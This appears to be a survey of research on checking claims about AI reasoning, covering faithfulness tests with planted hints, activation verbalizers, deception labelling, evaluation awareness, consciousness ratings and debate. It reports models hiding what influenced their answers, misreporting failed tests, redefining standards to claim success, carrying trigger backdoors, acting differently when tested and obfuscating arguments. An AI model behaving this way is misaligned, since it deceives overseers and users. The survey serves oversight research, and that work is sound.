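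When asked which culture was known as the temple-mound builders, the model correctly chose the Mississippian. With a hint attributed to a professor, it chose the Hohokam. In one reasoning text, it admitted that Mississippian seemed to fit best but deferred to the professor. In another, it simply asserted that the Hohokam had built temple mounds. A rater who saw only the second text might notice the factual mistake but could not discover its cause. When the professor's hint changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for an earlier DeepSeek model without training in extended reasoning.

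The ground truth is good but imperfect, because models also switched answers 1% to 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, compared with roughly 10% to 30% when there was a hint. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses a stricter design. Its hints always point to wrong answers, and it includes only questions that the model first answered correctly. The questions are also not multiple-choice, so a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

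Models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models in February and March 2026 and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint had changed the answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, classified the same cases with a second method. It counted any text containing certain phrases, such as "the professor suggested", as an acknowledgment and sent the rest to a panel of three AI judges.

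| What the hint said | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

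Nearly every text mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often judged that the text didn't present the professor's view as a reason for the answer. A text might include the professor's opinion and a plan to check it, then argue for the same option on other grounds. On these hints, the two methods agreed barely more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.06). Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the 12 models under one method and seventh under another. Young didn't compare the methods with human labels, so the results don't show which is closer to a careful reading.

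Non-experts could do this reading if the instructions asked separately whether the text mentions a professor and whether it acknowledges that the professor changed the answer. The first question takes only attention, but the second takes judgement, and raters will need examples of where to draw the line. They also need the reasoning text, not just the final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models suppress the admission, though short answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

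Even a rater who understands the reasoning text perfectly can only partly determine which steps produced the answer. A text that doesn't mention a planted hint that changed the answer has omitted a real cause, but even if it mentions the hint, the other steps may not have affected the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a cue favoring one verdict. Without the cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one step that measurably affected the verdict. With it, only 15% did, so in most responses even the sentences that mentioned the cue had no measurable effect.

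### Trained annotators and visible signs

Most reasoning texts come without a planted hint, so annotators have only the text to go on. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two specialists in language-model reasoning label more than 1,000 texts as faithful or unfaithful. The texts, from four models, covered logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. The annotators looked for signs such as skipped steps, sudden reversals and arguments that favored one option from the start. Under their instructions, a mistake alone was not grounds for marking a text unfaithful.

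The two annotators worked in three rounds. Each first labelled every text alone and recorded their confidence. They then discussed disagreements and doubtful cases, and finally checked each other's labels to try to reach agreement. Shen and colleagues discarded the cases that remained unresolved. The final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject. That is very high, but high agreement is expected once annotators have discussed their disagreements and the unresolved cases have been removed. The figure doesn't show how often they agreed before the discussion, which would be a better guide to how well a new annotator could label texts alone.

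The labels at least don't simply repeat whether the answer was right:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The annotators called 52% of texts with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of texts with right answers. A rater who called a text faithful only when its answer was right would match 68% of the annotators' labels, while one who called every text faithful would match 67%.

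It is unclear whether the annotators were right about the models, because nobody altered the steps to see what the model would do. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they used visible signs because the model's actual reasoning can't be observed. One text traced the word "coma" to a Greek word for deep sleep and correctly concluded that it had never been an abbreviation. The annotators marked the text as unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the steps contain no obvious reversal, and the model may well have relied on the Greek origin.

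Shen and colleagues also used the labels to score automatic methods of detecting unfaithful texts, using F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. For Llama 3.1's answers to logic questions, an AI judge that read the whole text scored 77.7. Five methods that changed something and checked whether the answer changed scored between 27.6 and 52.6, and random guessing scored 35.4. Shen and colleagues conclude that AI judges work best. But the AI judge's instructions described the same signs that the annotators looked for, so its high score may only mean that it read the texts as they did. The other methods at least test the model, though they have weaknesses too, such as failing to detect steps that the text repeats.

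Planted hints could provide a fairer test of annotators, whether lay or trained. A researcher could pair two texts that reach the same wrong answer, one in which the model got the answer from a hint and one in which it had no hint. The researcher would hide the hint from raters and use only texts that don't mention it. Raters would say which answer came from the hint. Guessing would be right half the time, and raters couldn't succeed just by spotting the mistake, because it appears in both texts.

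## Claims about what a model believes, intends or feels

"The model knew it was concealing its mistake" combines several claims, and a rater who accepts the sentence accepts all of them. Suppose an AI agent writes a program, runs ten tests on it and gets one failure, then tells the user that the program works. Anyone who reads the log can check that a test failed and that the report leaves this out. The words "knew" and "concealing" add three more claims:

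| What the sentence adds | How someone could test it |
|---|---|
| Information about the failed test was present in the model's activations when it wrote the report. | Train a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on cases with known answers and apply it to this one. |
| The model used that information in writing the report. | Alter the information inside the model and see whether the report changes. |
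| The model meant the report to mislead the user. | Researchers have no agreed test. |

Each of these claims can be true while the ones below it are false. A model's activations may contain information that does not influence what it writes. The information may also influence the report without the model trying to mislead anyone, for example if an earlier message described the failed test as unreliable.

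*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the result of a rigged tool and repeated an answer it had reached earlier. A description of its activations suggested that it was relying on the earlier answer, and tracing the computation confirmed this. These findings show where the answer came from, but not whether the model intended the user to think it came from the tool.

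Testing the first two claims requires access to the model's activations and the skill to work with them. Activation verbalizers seem to remove this obstacle because they turn activations into English that anyone can read.

### How one model describes another's activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, the natural language autoencoder, uses two models adapted from the one under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It works as follows:

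1. The researchers run the model under study on a text and record its activation at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. They insert this activation into the verbalizer's prompt, in a place where a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and computes an activation from it.
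4. Software measures the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one. Training rewards the verbalizer when the distance is small and adjusts the reconstructor to make it smaller.

The score for the whole system is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the reconstructions give an error of 0.3, the score is 0.7. The verbalizers for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

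The method needs no human labels, which helps because nobody knows what most activations mean. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state, nothing in the training objective requires the text to be true, or even readable. To make it readable, they trained both models on summaries of ordinary text by Claude Opus 4.5 before the main training, and afterwards penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The fluent English therefore comes from training for style, and a lay reader shouldn't take it as a sign of accuracy.

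### Identifying an activation without describing it

A description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a description that links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and also claims that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The link to those words may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. If someone replaced the claim about softening bad news with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

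Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with the Dallas question was a stricter test. If "Texas" had been the wrong label for the features they replaced, the model would probably not have switched its answer to Sacramento.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the score depends on individual claims. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of web text by a publicly released verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, then changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, while 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02 and 1.6% by more than 0.10. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, but masking its content words made the score collapse. The score evidently depends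 much more on the general topic than on particular facts.

More than 2% of the claims may have been true, since a true claim may make no difference to the reconstruction. The figure is also a lower bound, because in a control, Dingeto's method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the real share would be about 8%, which is still small. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own test was somewhat more favorable, in that removing a true claim about the text harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. The pattern was noisy, though, and they found that the share of false claims did not fall during training.

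In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used a reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader and gave it two tasks. In the first, it had to tell the description of an activation from descriptions of activations in other conversations, and it was right in all 320 comparisons. In the second, it had to tell the true description from a fluent copy with one claim made false. It picked the true version 60.2% of the time over 35 cases, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is compatible with the 50% expected from guessing.

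Denamganaï treats the reconstructor as an unusually well-placed reader because it can compare each description with the real activation. But a layperson might do much better on these particular claims, because all the false ones were about the conversation, and anyone with a copy of it could look them up. Denamganaï did not test claims about the model's own processing, which a reader can't check this way.

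A reader could also misunderstand a description that the reconstructor decodes correctly. Dingeto trained small verbalizers on artificial stories and marketplace scenes in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. For example, the verbalizer might write "umbrella" whenever the story contained a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn to treat "umbrella" as "lamp". With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Denamganaï looked for private codes in a released verbalizer and found none, since rewording its descriptions barely affected the reconstruction. Private codes may therefore arise only with certain kinds of training, but a lay reader cannot detect them.

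### Checks that don't rely on the description

Researchers can test part of a description by editing it and seeing whether the model's behavior changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested the model was going to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time. A lay rater could score this test by reading only the last word of each couplet.

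Even a successful edit may leave it unclear whether the model had a belief. In another experiment, the researchers changed a description so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward. The model's choices changed, which the researchers interpreted as a change in its view of what would earn a reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit may have worked like an extra instruction in the prompt. The experiment shows that something in the activation affected the choice, though it could be called something other than a belief.

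Researchers can also use facts that they know and the model has to infer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses blog posts by people of known age, prose from known historical periods, and English essays by people with nine different native languages. If a description suggests that the writer is a teenager, a layperson can check it against the writer's recorded age. Guessing would be right about a third of the time for three equally common age groups and a ninth of the time for nine languages. These tasks can show that a verbalizer reports information the model has inferred, but not that it describes the model's intentions correctly.

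Independent probes can check claims one at a time. Dingeto added small classifiers to a model during training so that chosen content would stay readable in its activations, then trained fresh probes to read it. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, a probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. Dingeto then edited descriptions to make them false while keeping the reconstruction score high. The probe still scored true claims above false ones 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model fell to 51%, about chance.

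This method requires the researcher to choose the content in advance and train the model accordingly. Dingeto's content was also simple, such as whether a particular word was present. Training a probe for "meant to mislead" would require examples in which researchers already knew that the model meant to mislead.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the same problem when they studied whether Claude suspected it was being tested. They could not observe the model's beliefs, so they checked whether the measurements changed as expected. Descriptions mentioned suspicion more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. They concluded that the method can detect unspoken suspicion. Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state representing artificial-looking text would produce the same pattern. The results do support the narrower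 claim that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. To show that this state is suspicion, a researcher would have to predict and test for an effect that suspicion would have and an artificial prompt alone would not. Karvonen and colleagues found that a verbalizer didn't help AI agents predict a model's behavior, which is a reason to run that test before trusting the description.

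### Labelling deception

Many studies label deception from what the model wrote. In *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), two specialists in AI deception labelled 600 responses from DeepSeek-R1. Each scenario gave the model a reason to mislead someone, such as a financial adviser under pressure to misrepresent risk, and the model had to write a "thought" about the situation and then a response. The specialists' kappa was 0.87 for the thoughts and 0.84 for the responses. About 39.5% of the thoughts ended up labelled deceptive. If both specialists used the label at that rate, they would agree by chance on 52% of the thoughts, and a kappa of 0.87 would mean that they actually agreed on about 94%.

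Such high agreement shows that two trained people can apply the same definition in the same way, which makes the labels repeatable and useful for comparing models. But both specialists read the same text, so if it was misleading about what happened inside the model, they would probably make the same mistake. Cai and colleagues call it an open problem to establish from the outside whether a model knowingly chose to deceive. Their automated method therefore examines how each fact given to the model is handled in the response, such as whether it is left out or made vague.

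Whether a response is labelled deceptive can depend heavily on the model's stated thought. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models impossible software tasks, such as proving from a few tests that a system has no defects. If the model acknowledged the problem in its stated thought but promised success in its answer, they labelled the response deceptive. If the thought showed no sign that the model recognized the problem, they attributed the same answer to hallucination or a lack of ability. Two researchers agreed on 92% of the 50 responses they both labelled.

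This is a sensible way to separate lying from error, but the model wrote the thought on request, and the experiments with planted hints showed that such text can leave out a real influence on the answer. A model that recognized the problem but didn't write that down would be classed as mistaken. A lay rater can reliably check a smaller part of the claim, which is whether the model changed the standard it was given. Under pressure, GPT-5.5 redefined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no known defects serious enough to block it, and concluded that the system qualified. A rater can see this change by comparing the request with the answer, without knowing why the model made it.

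*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) compared an AI monitor's labels with the majority labels of student volunteers. To flag a response as deceptive, the monitor had to identify who would be misled, what false belief they would form and what evidence pointed to a deliberate attempt. Ordinary mistakes and openly harmful advice did not count. The monitor flagged 88.9% of the responses that the students had called deceptive, and the students agreed with 94.4% of its flags, for an F1 of 0.916.

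These figures imply that the students labelled about 68% of the responses deceptive. A monitor that flagged every response would therefore score an F1 of 0.81, which makes 0.916 less impressive. The corresponding kappa is about 0.75, which is still good. However, the comparison left out responses that the students labelled "Unclear", which were probably the hardest to judge.

Asad and colleagues state that agreement does not establish accuracy and that no ground truth for deception exists for these responses. They gave the monitor's instructions to three other AI models, then had those models and the monitor judge 600 responses. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 69.5% to 89.8%, so even detailed shared instructions could be interpreted differently.

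### Asking the model what it believes

Asad and colleagues also asked models how likely their answers were to be correct and how firmly they could defend them. When told to give a false answer with maximum certainty, Qwen3-32B rated its answers in one set of scenarios at 0.85 for defensibility and 0.05 for correctness. Even when nobody had asked for false answers, two models rated a response that the monitor had flagged as less likely to be correct than an unflagged one in 72% to 88% of comparisons.

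This could be a useful warning sign, but it failed for some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely after a trigger, such as a woman's name in the prompt. On average, two of these models rated their false answers 84% and 87% likely to be true. The models may have adopted the false answers as their own or only learned to give them high ratings, and a rater who sees just the answer and the rating can't tell which.

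Confident wording can make a rater's job harder. Student annotators compared two deceptive answers to the same question, and in 78% of cases they said they would be more likely to follow the one the model had rated easier to defend. The answers may have differed in other ways, so confidence may not fully explain their choices.

People's accounts of their own minds can also be wrong. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, and many participants then gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The experimenters knew these explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choice. When a model explains its intentions, researchers usually have no such record.

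### When two explanations predict the same behavior

More testing can often rule out an explanation of a model's behavior, but more than one may remain. Suppose one model always reports its mistakes, while another reports them only when a prompt looks like a test. If every prompt in an evaluation looks like a test, the two models will behave identically. Even a large group of raters who read every transcript correctly could not tell which model they had.

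*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this formally. An evaluation covers only a limited set of interactions. Let *P*₁(*D*) be the probability of results *D* if the first explanation is true, and *P*₂(*D*) the probability if the second is true. When *P*₁(*D*) = *P*₂(*D*) for every result the evaluation could produce, no analysis of the results can distinguish the two explanations. The explanations may still predict different behavior outside the evaluation.

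The argument assumes that a model can detect some sign that it is being evaluated and can behave differently elsewhere. To show that this is possible, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply when a prompt openly signalled a test. Its behavior changed when prompts conveyed the same purpose indirectly. This result does not show how often ordinary models behave this way.

A tester who discovers the difference may still not know its cause. The model might be hiding something from its testers, or it might have learned a narrow habit from its training examples. Santos-Grueiro's result covers both cases because they look the same within the evaluation, but only the first is "concealing" in the everyday sense.

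Behavioral tests are still worth running, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges, because they can uncover failures and rule out some explanations. For example, a tester could remove signs that the model is being tested and check whether it still reports its mistakes. Evidence from inside the model could rule out more explanations, but only if the tool used to obtain it has also passed a test.

### Attributing consciousness and feelings

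Claims that a model feels something are harder still to verify. Surveys can measure how readily people attribute experiences to models, but not whether the models have them. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 adults in South Korea for *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*. Participants read a short explanation of subjective consciousness and rated how conscious the AI seemed in 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus. They then rated how likely it was overall that the model had subjective consciousness, from 1 ("completely unlikely") to 5.

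| Rating | Participants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9% |
| 2 | 14.6% |
| 3 | 30.1% |
| 4 | 30.9% |
| 5 | 15.4% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that more than 90% of participants thought AI could be conscious in some way, based on the share who gave a rating above 1. This overstates the result, since someone who chose 2 may well have meant "unlikely". A safer reading is that 46% leaned towards consciousness and 24% leaned against it. The sample was also unusual in that about 94% had a university degree, 87% had used a chatbot, and everyone had just read 99 passages that the researchers had chosen.

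Participants tended to rate the model as more conscious when it reflected on itself or expressed emotions, and as less conscious when a passage was full of factual knowledge. They also used different standards, so fluent language raised one group's ratings and lowered another's. A developer could change many of these ratings just by instructing the model to talk about its feelings more or less often, so the ratings can't measure what the model experiences.

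Ratings can change even when the model's text doesn't. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 470 US adults without a background in computing. Participants watched either no video or a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities on a 7-point scale.

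| Type of capacity | After the companion video | In the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The effect remained after the researchers removed the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned. It appeared again nine months later, when 604 new participants rated ten of the capacities. Half a point is a modest change, and even the companion group gave low ratings for emotional capacities. But the language models were the same for both groups, so only the video can explain the difference. Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings.

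The groupings, which came from statistical patterns in the answers, are also relevant to the claim about concealment. "Knowing things" fell into the cognitive group, which averaged 4.60 across all participants. "Having intentions" and "holding beliefs" fell into the group the researchers called emotional, which averaged 1.75. Laypeople may therefore accept that a model "knew" about a mistake much more readily than that it "intended" to hide it, even when they judge both claims from the same transcript.

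In Kang and colleagues' study, participants who scored higher on questions about their knowledge of language models tended to think AI consciousness more likely (a correlation of 0.34), as did those who used chatbots more often (0.31). The participants were members of the public, not specialists, and people who find AI impressive may both learn more about it and be more inclined to attribute consciousness to it. Still, the correlations are evidence against the idea that people see minds in models only because they don't know how models work.

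Whether experts could determine if a model is conscious depends on what consciousness is. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of. If they are right, someone who can inspect a model could check whether it has the processes that a theory of consciousness requires. But theories disagree about which processes matter, so two experts could agree on every detail of the computation and still disagree about whether the model has experiences. Others argue that consciousness depends on a living body, in which case knowledge of biology would matter more than knowledge of machine learning. Skeptics argue that no outside observation can establish whether anything has experiences, in which case experts would be no better able to judge than laypeople.

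Claims about belief and intention may be more testable than claims about feeling. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work Chen and colleagues used to design their videos, argued that a system has beliefs if treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals reliably predicts what it does. On this view, "the model believes that the test failed" implies that the model will act accordingly in other situations, such as when someone asks which part of the program needs repair. A researcher could set up those situations, and lay raters could check the results. Critics reply that a system might behave as if it had beliefs and still have none, and further tests of behavior could not resolve that disagreement.

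## Splitting a claim into parts that non-experts can check

A claim that no lay rater could judge as a whole often has parts that anyone can check. "The model knew it was concealing its mistake" turned out to contain an observation about a log, two things to test inside the model, and a question that researchers cannot yet test. Splitting a claim deliberately takes five steps:

1. State the claim in a form that could turn out to be false.
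2. List everything that must be true for it to hold.
3. Mark each part as an observation (someone can read it off the record), an experiment (someone has to run or measure something) or an interpretation (someone has to judge what the results mean).
4. Assign each part. Lay raters can take most observations, software can run most experiments, and interpretations usually go to experts.
5. Check that the parts together imply the whole, by trying to describe a case in which every part is true and the claim is still false. If there is one, the list is incomplete.

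### A worked example

Suppose a researcher reports that "this feature makes the model refuse medical questions". "Makes" could mean that the model would stop refusing without the feature, or that switching the feature on is enough to produce a refusal. The two meanings need different experiments. If the researcher means the first, a testable version might be "Suppressing this feature cuts refusals of medical questions by at least half and hardly changes refusals of other questions."

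Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that a claim of this type is falsifiable only if the component is stable, the effects of intervening on it are predictable, and there are clear criteria for success or failure. Choosing the "at least half" before running the experiment provides a criterion. The claim then splits as follows:

| What must be true | Kind | Who checks it |
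|---|---|---|
| The medical questions are medical and the comparison questions are not. | Observation | Lay raters |
| The model normally refuses many questions of both types. | Observation | Lay raters read the replies. |
| The feature is active when the model refuses medical questions. | Experiment | Software records the activations. |
| Suppressing the feature cuts these refusals by at least half. | Experiment | Software suppresses it, and lay raters label the replies without knowing which version they see. |
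| Suppressing a comparable feature does not. | Experiment | An expert chooses the feature, then software and lay raters proceed as before. |
| Refusals of other questions hardly change. | Experiment | Software and lay raters |
| The feature itself explains these results, and they hold beyond the questions tested. | Interpretation | An expert |

Lay raters need a rule for borderline replies, such as a reply that declines to give a diagnosis but explains what usually causes a rash. They also need a third option for unreadable text, because interfering with a feature can garble a model's output. A rater who could only choose between "refusal" and "not a refusal" would mark garbled text as "not a refusal", which would make the experiment look more successful than it was.

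Now suppose the raters' labels give these numbers of refusals, out of 200 questions of each type:

| Questions | Normal model | Feature suppressed | Comparison feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 120 | 30 | 116 |
| About weapons | 150 | 40 | 147 |

Refusals of medical questions fall by three quarters, but refusals of questions about weapons fall by nearly as much. The feature seems to affect refusal in general, so the claim is false as stated. If the researcher had left out the weapons questions, every remaining observation and experiment would have supported the claim, even if the lay raters had labelled every reply correctly.

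The expert's part is harder to reduce to a rule. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a "refusal" feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also note that the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs, and that several features can appear to control the same behavior. An expert would therefore want results for individual questions as well as totals, and tests in other formats. The expert also has to interpret clear failures, which Sharkey and colleagues explain may mean that the description of the component was wrong, or that the researchers divided the network into the wrong components.

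### Checklists for interpretability claims

Published checklists help with the second step because they list parts that people tend to forget. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) pairs common pitfalls with guidelines for auditors. For four of these guidelines, the table separates what a careful reader could find in a paper from what takes expertise to judge.

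| Guideline | Did the researchers report it? | Was it adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the method on a baseline with nothing to find, such as a random model. | Is there a score for the random model? | Is the random model a fair match for the real one? |
| Intervene on the component. | Did they suppress or alter it? | Would altering something else have had the same effect? |
| Report negative cases. | Do they list failures? | Did they look where failures were likely? |
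| Test on new kinds of input. | Are there results for new inputs? | Do the new inputs differ in a way that could break the claim? |

In the refusal example, the researcher could choose a comparison feature that is never active on medical questions. Suppressing it would change nothing, so a lay rater would correctly tick the box for reporting a control even though the control was worthless. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor, and they want guidelines to be one part of an evaluation rather than the final test.

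Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make a related point about causal claims: "validation is not identification". They describe a study in which researchers altered a model's activations along a direction that seemed to represent a known feature, and the behavior changed as expected. Altering the activations along a direction at right angles to the first produced the same change, so the experiment did not identify the feature as the cause. Lin and Liu propose that papers state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy for establishing the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

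None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, and eight wholly or partly substituted a performance measure for one. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers, but only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so its results don't cover the main texts.

In the larger audit, coders agreed on what type of claim an abstract made in 80% of cases (kappa 0.56), but they agreed on whether it disclosed assumptions in only 57% (kappa 0.26). This was mainly because they disagreed about whether informal remarks on limitations counted. Even checking whether something was reported takes judgement when authors scatter it through the text. If papers had to disclose their assumptions in a section with a fixed heading, a lay rater could check for them.

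### Factored cognition and book summaries

Factored cognition splits intellectual work among people who each see only a small piece of it. The research organization Ought (2020) tested it on claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was right or at least 90% sure was wrong. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then supported it with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

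Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With the fullest arguments, which averaged about four steps, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting everything. However, Ought chose the passing score and the way of combining judges after seeing the results, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the experiment could not show whether the fullest arguments worked better than simpler ones.

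Under one of those other settings, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the points contradicted this. The second expert had no way to object, because no quotation can show that something is absent. The fifth step of the procedure, checking that the parts imply the whole, was missing here.

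Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used the same idea to train a version of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Software cut a novel into sections. The model summarized each section, then summarized the summaries until one remained for the whole book. People could write or compare summaries at any level without reading the book. Collecting each example from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

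Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 new books and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. Ratings for whole books were lower than ratings for any of the separate tasks, because mistakes at the lower levels carried over into the higher ones.

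Splitting the task caused some of the mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A rater who saw only that passage might well have approved the summary. Wu and colleagues also describe themes, such as growing resentment, that a novel builds from details that are each too minor to include in a chapter summary. A model's behavior could similarly depend on many components, each with an effect too small for a rater to notice.

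### How errors accumulate

Suppose a claim has ten parts, and a rater judges each one correctly 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of judging all ten correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A rule that accepts a claim only when every part passes will therefore reject a true claim about 40% of the time.

The rule is much better at stopping false claims. A claim with exactly one false part is accepted only if the rater misses that part (5%) and approves the other nine (63%), which happens about 3% of the time. Ought's results were skewed the same way, with 14 of 24 true claims rejected, although Ought had also chosen its settings to keep false acceptances low.

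Having several people check each part, and taking the majority answer, helps a good deal:

| Raters per part | Each part correct | All ten parts correct | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 10 |
| 3 | 99.3% | 93% | 30 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99% | 50 |

This improvement depends on the raters making different mistakes. If the 5% consists entirely of parts that everyone gets wrong, adding raters will leave the result at 60%. If everyone gets 2% of parts wrong and the other mistakes are independent, adding raters cannot raise the result above 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. The missing evidence in Ought's film claims was probably a shared error of this kind, and more judges with the same instructions would mostly have repeated it. They might have caught it if the question had been worded differently, for example as "What would the reviewer have to say for this to be true, and where do they say it?"

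### Flaws that nobody can locate

Splitting can also fail when the raters make no mistakes. Barnes and Christiano found this in *Debate update* while testing debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. In their tests, people played all the roles. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with so many steps that neither debater could find the flaw, though both knew there was one. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

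Their simplest example concerns a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and splits the claim into "no prime factor below X" and "no prime factor above X". At least one of these is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, which no practical computer can do.

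Suppose the debater instead splits the range of possible factors into ten smaller ranges, only one of which contains a factor. A judge who picks a range at random has a one in ten chance of choosing the one with the factor. If the debater splits every range into ten again, the chance falls to one in a hundred, so nearly every step the judge checks will be true.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, because it looks so unlike an honest one. They were more worried by debates about physics problems, where debaters could produce dishonest arguments that Barnes and Christiano couldn't tell apart from honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater chooses a supporting claim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes this claim, then supports it in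 the same way. After enough rounds, the debater has collected several false assumptions and can defend almost anything.

An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and the other side can always reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that step-by-step checking supports a conclusion either when the argument is short enough for someone to find a single flaw or when it would take many flaws to overturn it. Some claims about AI cognition meet neither condition. The claim "None of this model's 100,000 features helps it deceive users" splits into 100,000 parts, and a single false part makes the whole claim false.

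### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose changing who has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into parts. Another, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. The prover splits that part again, and the debate continues until the parts are small enough for a person to judge. The prover's reward is proportional to the size of the errors it correctly identifies.

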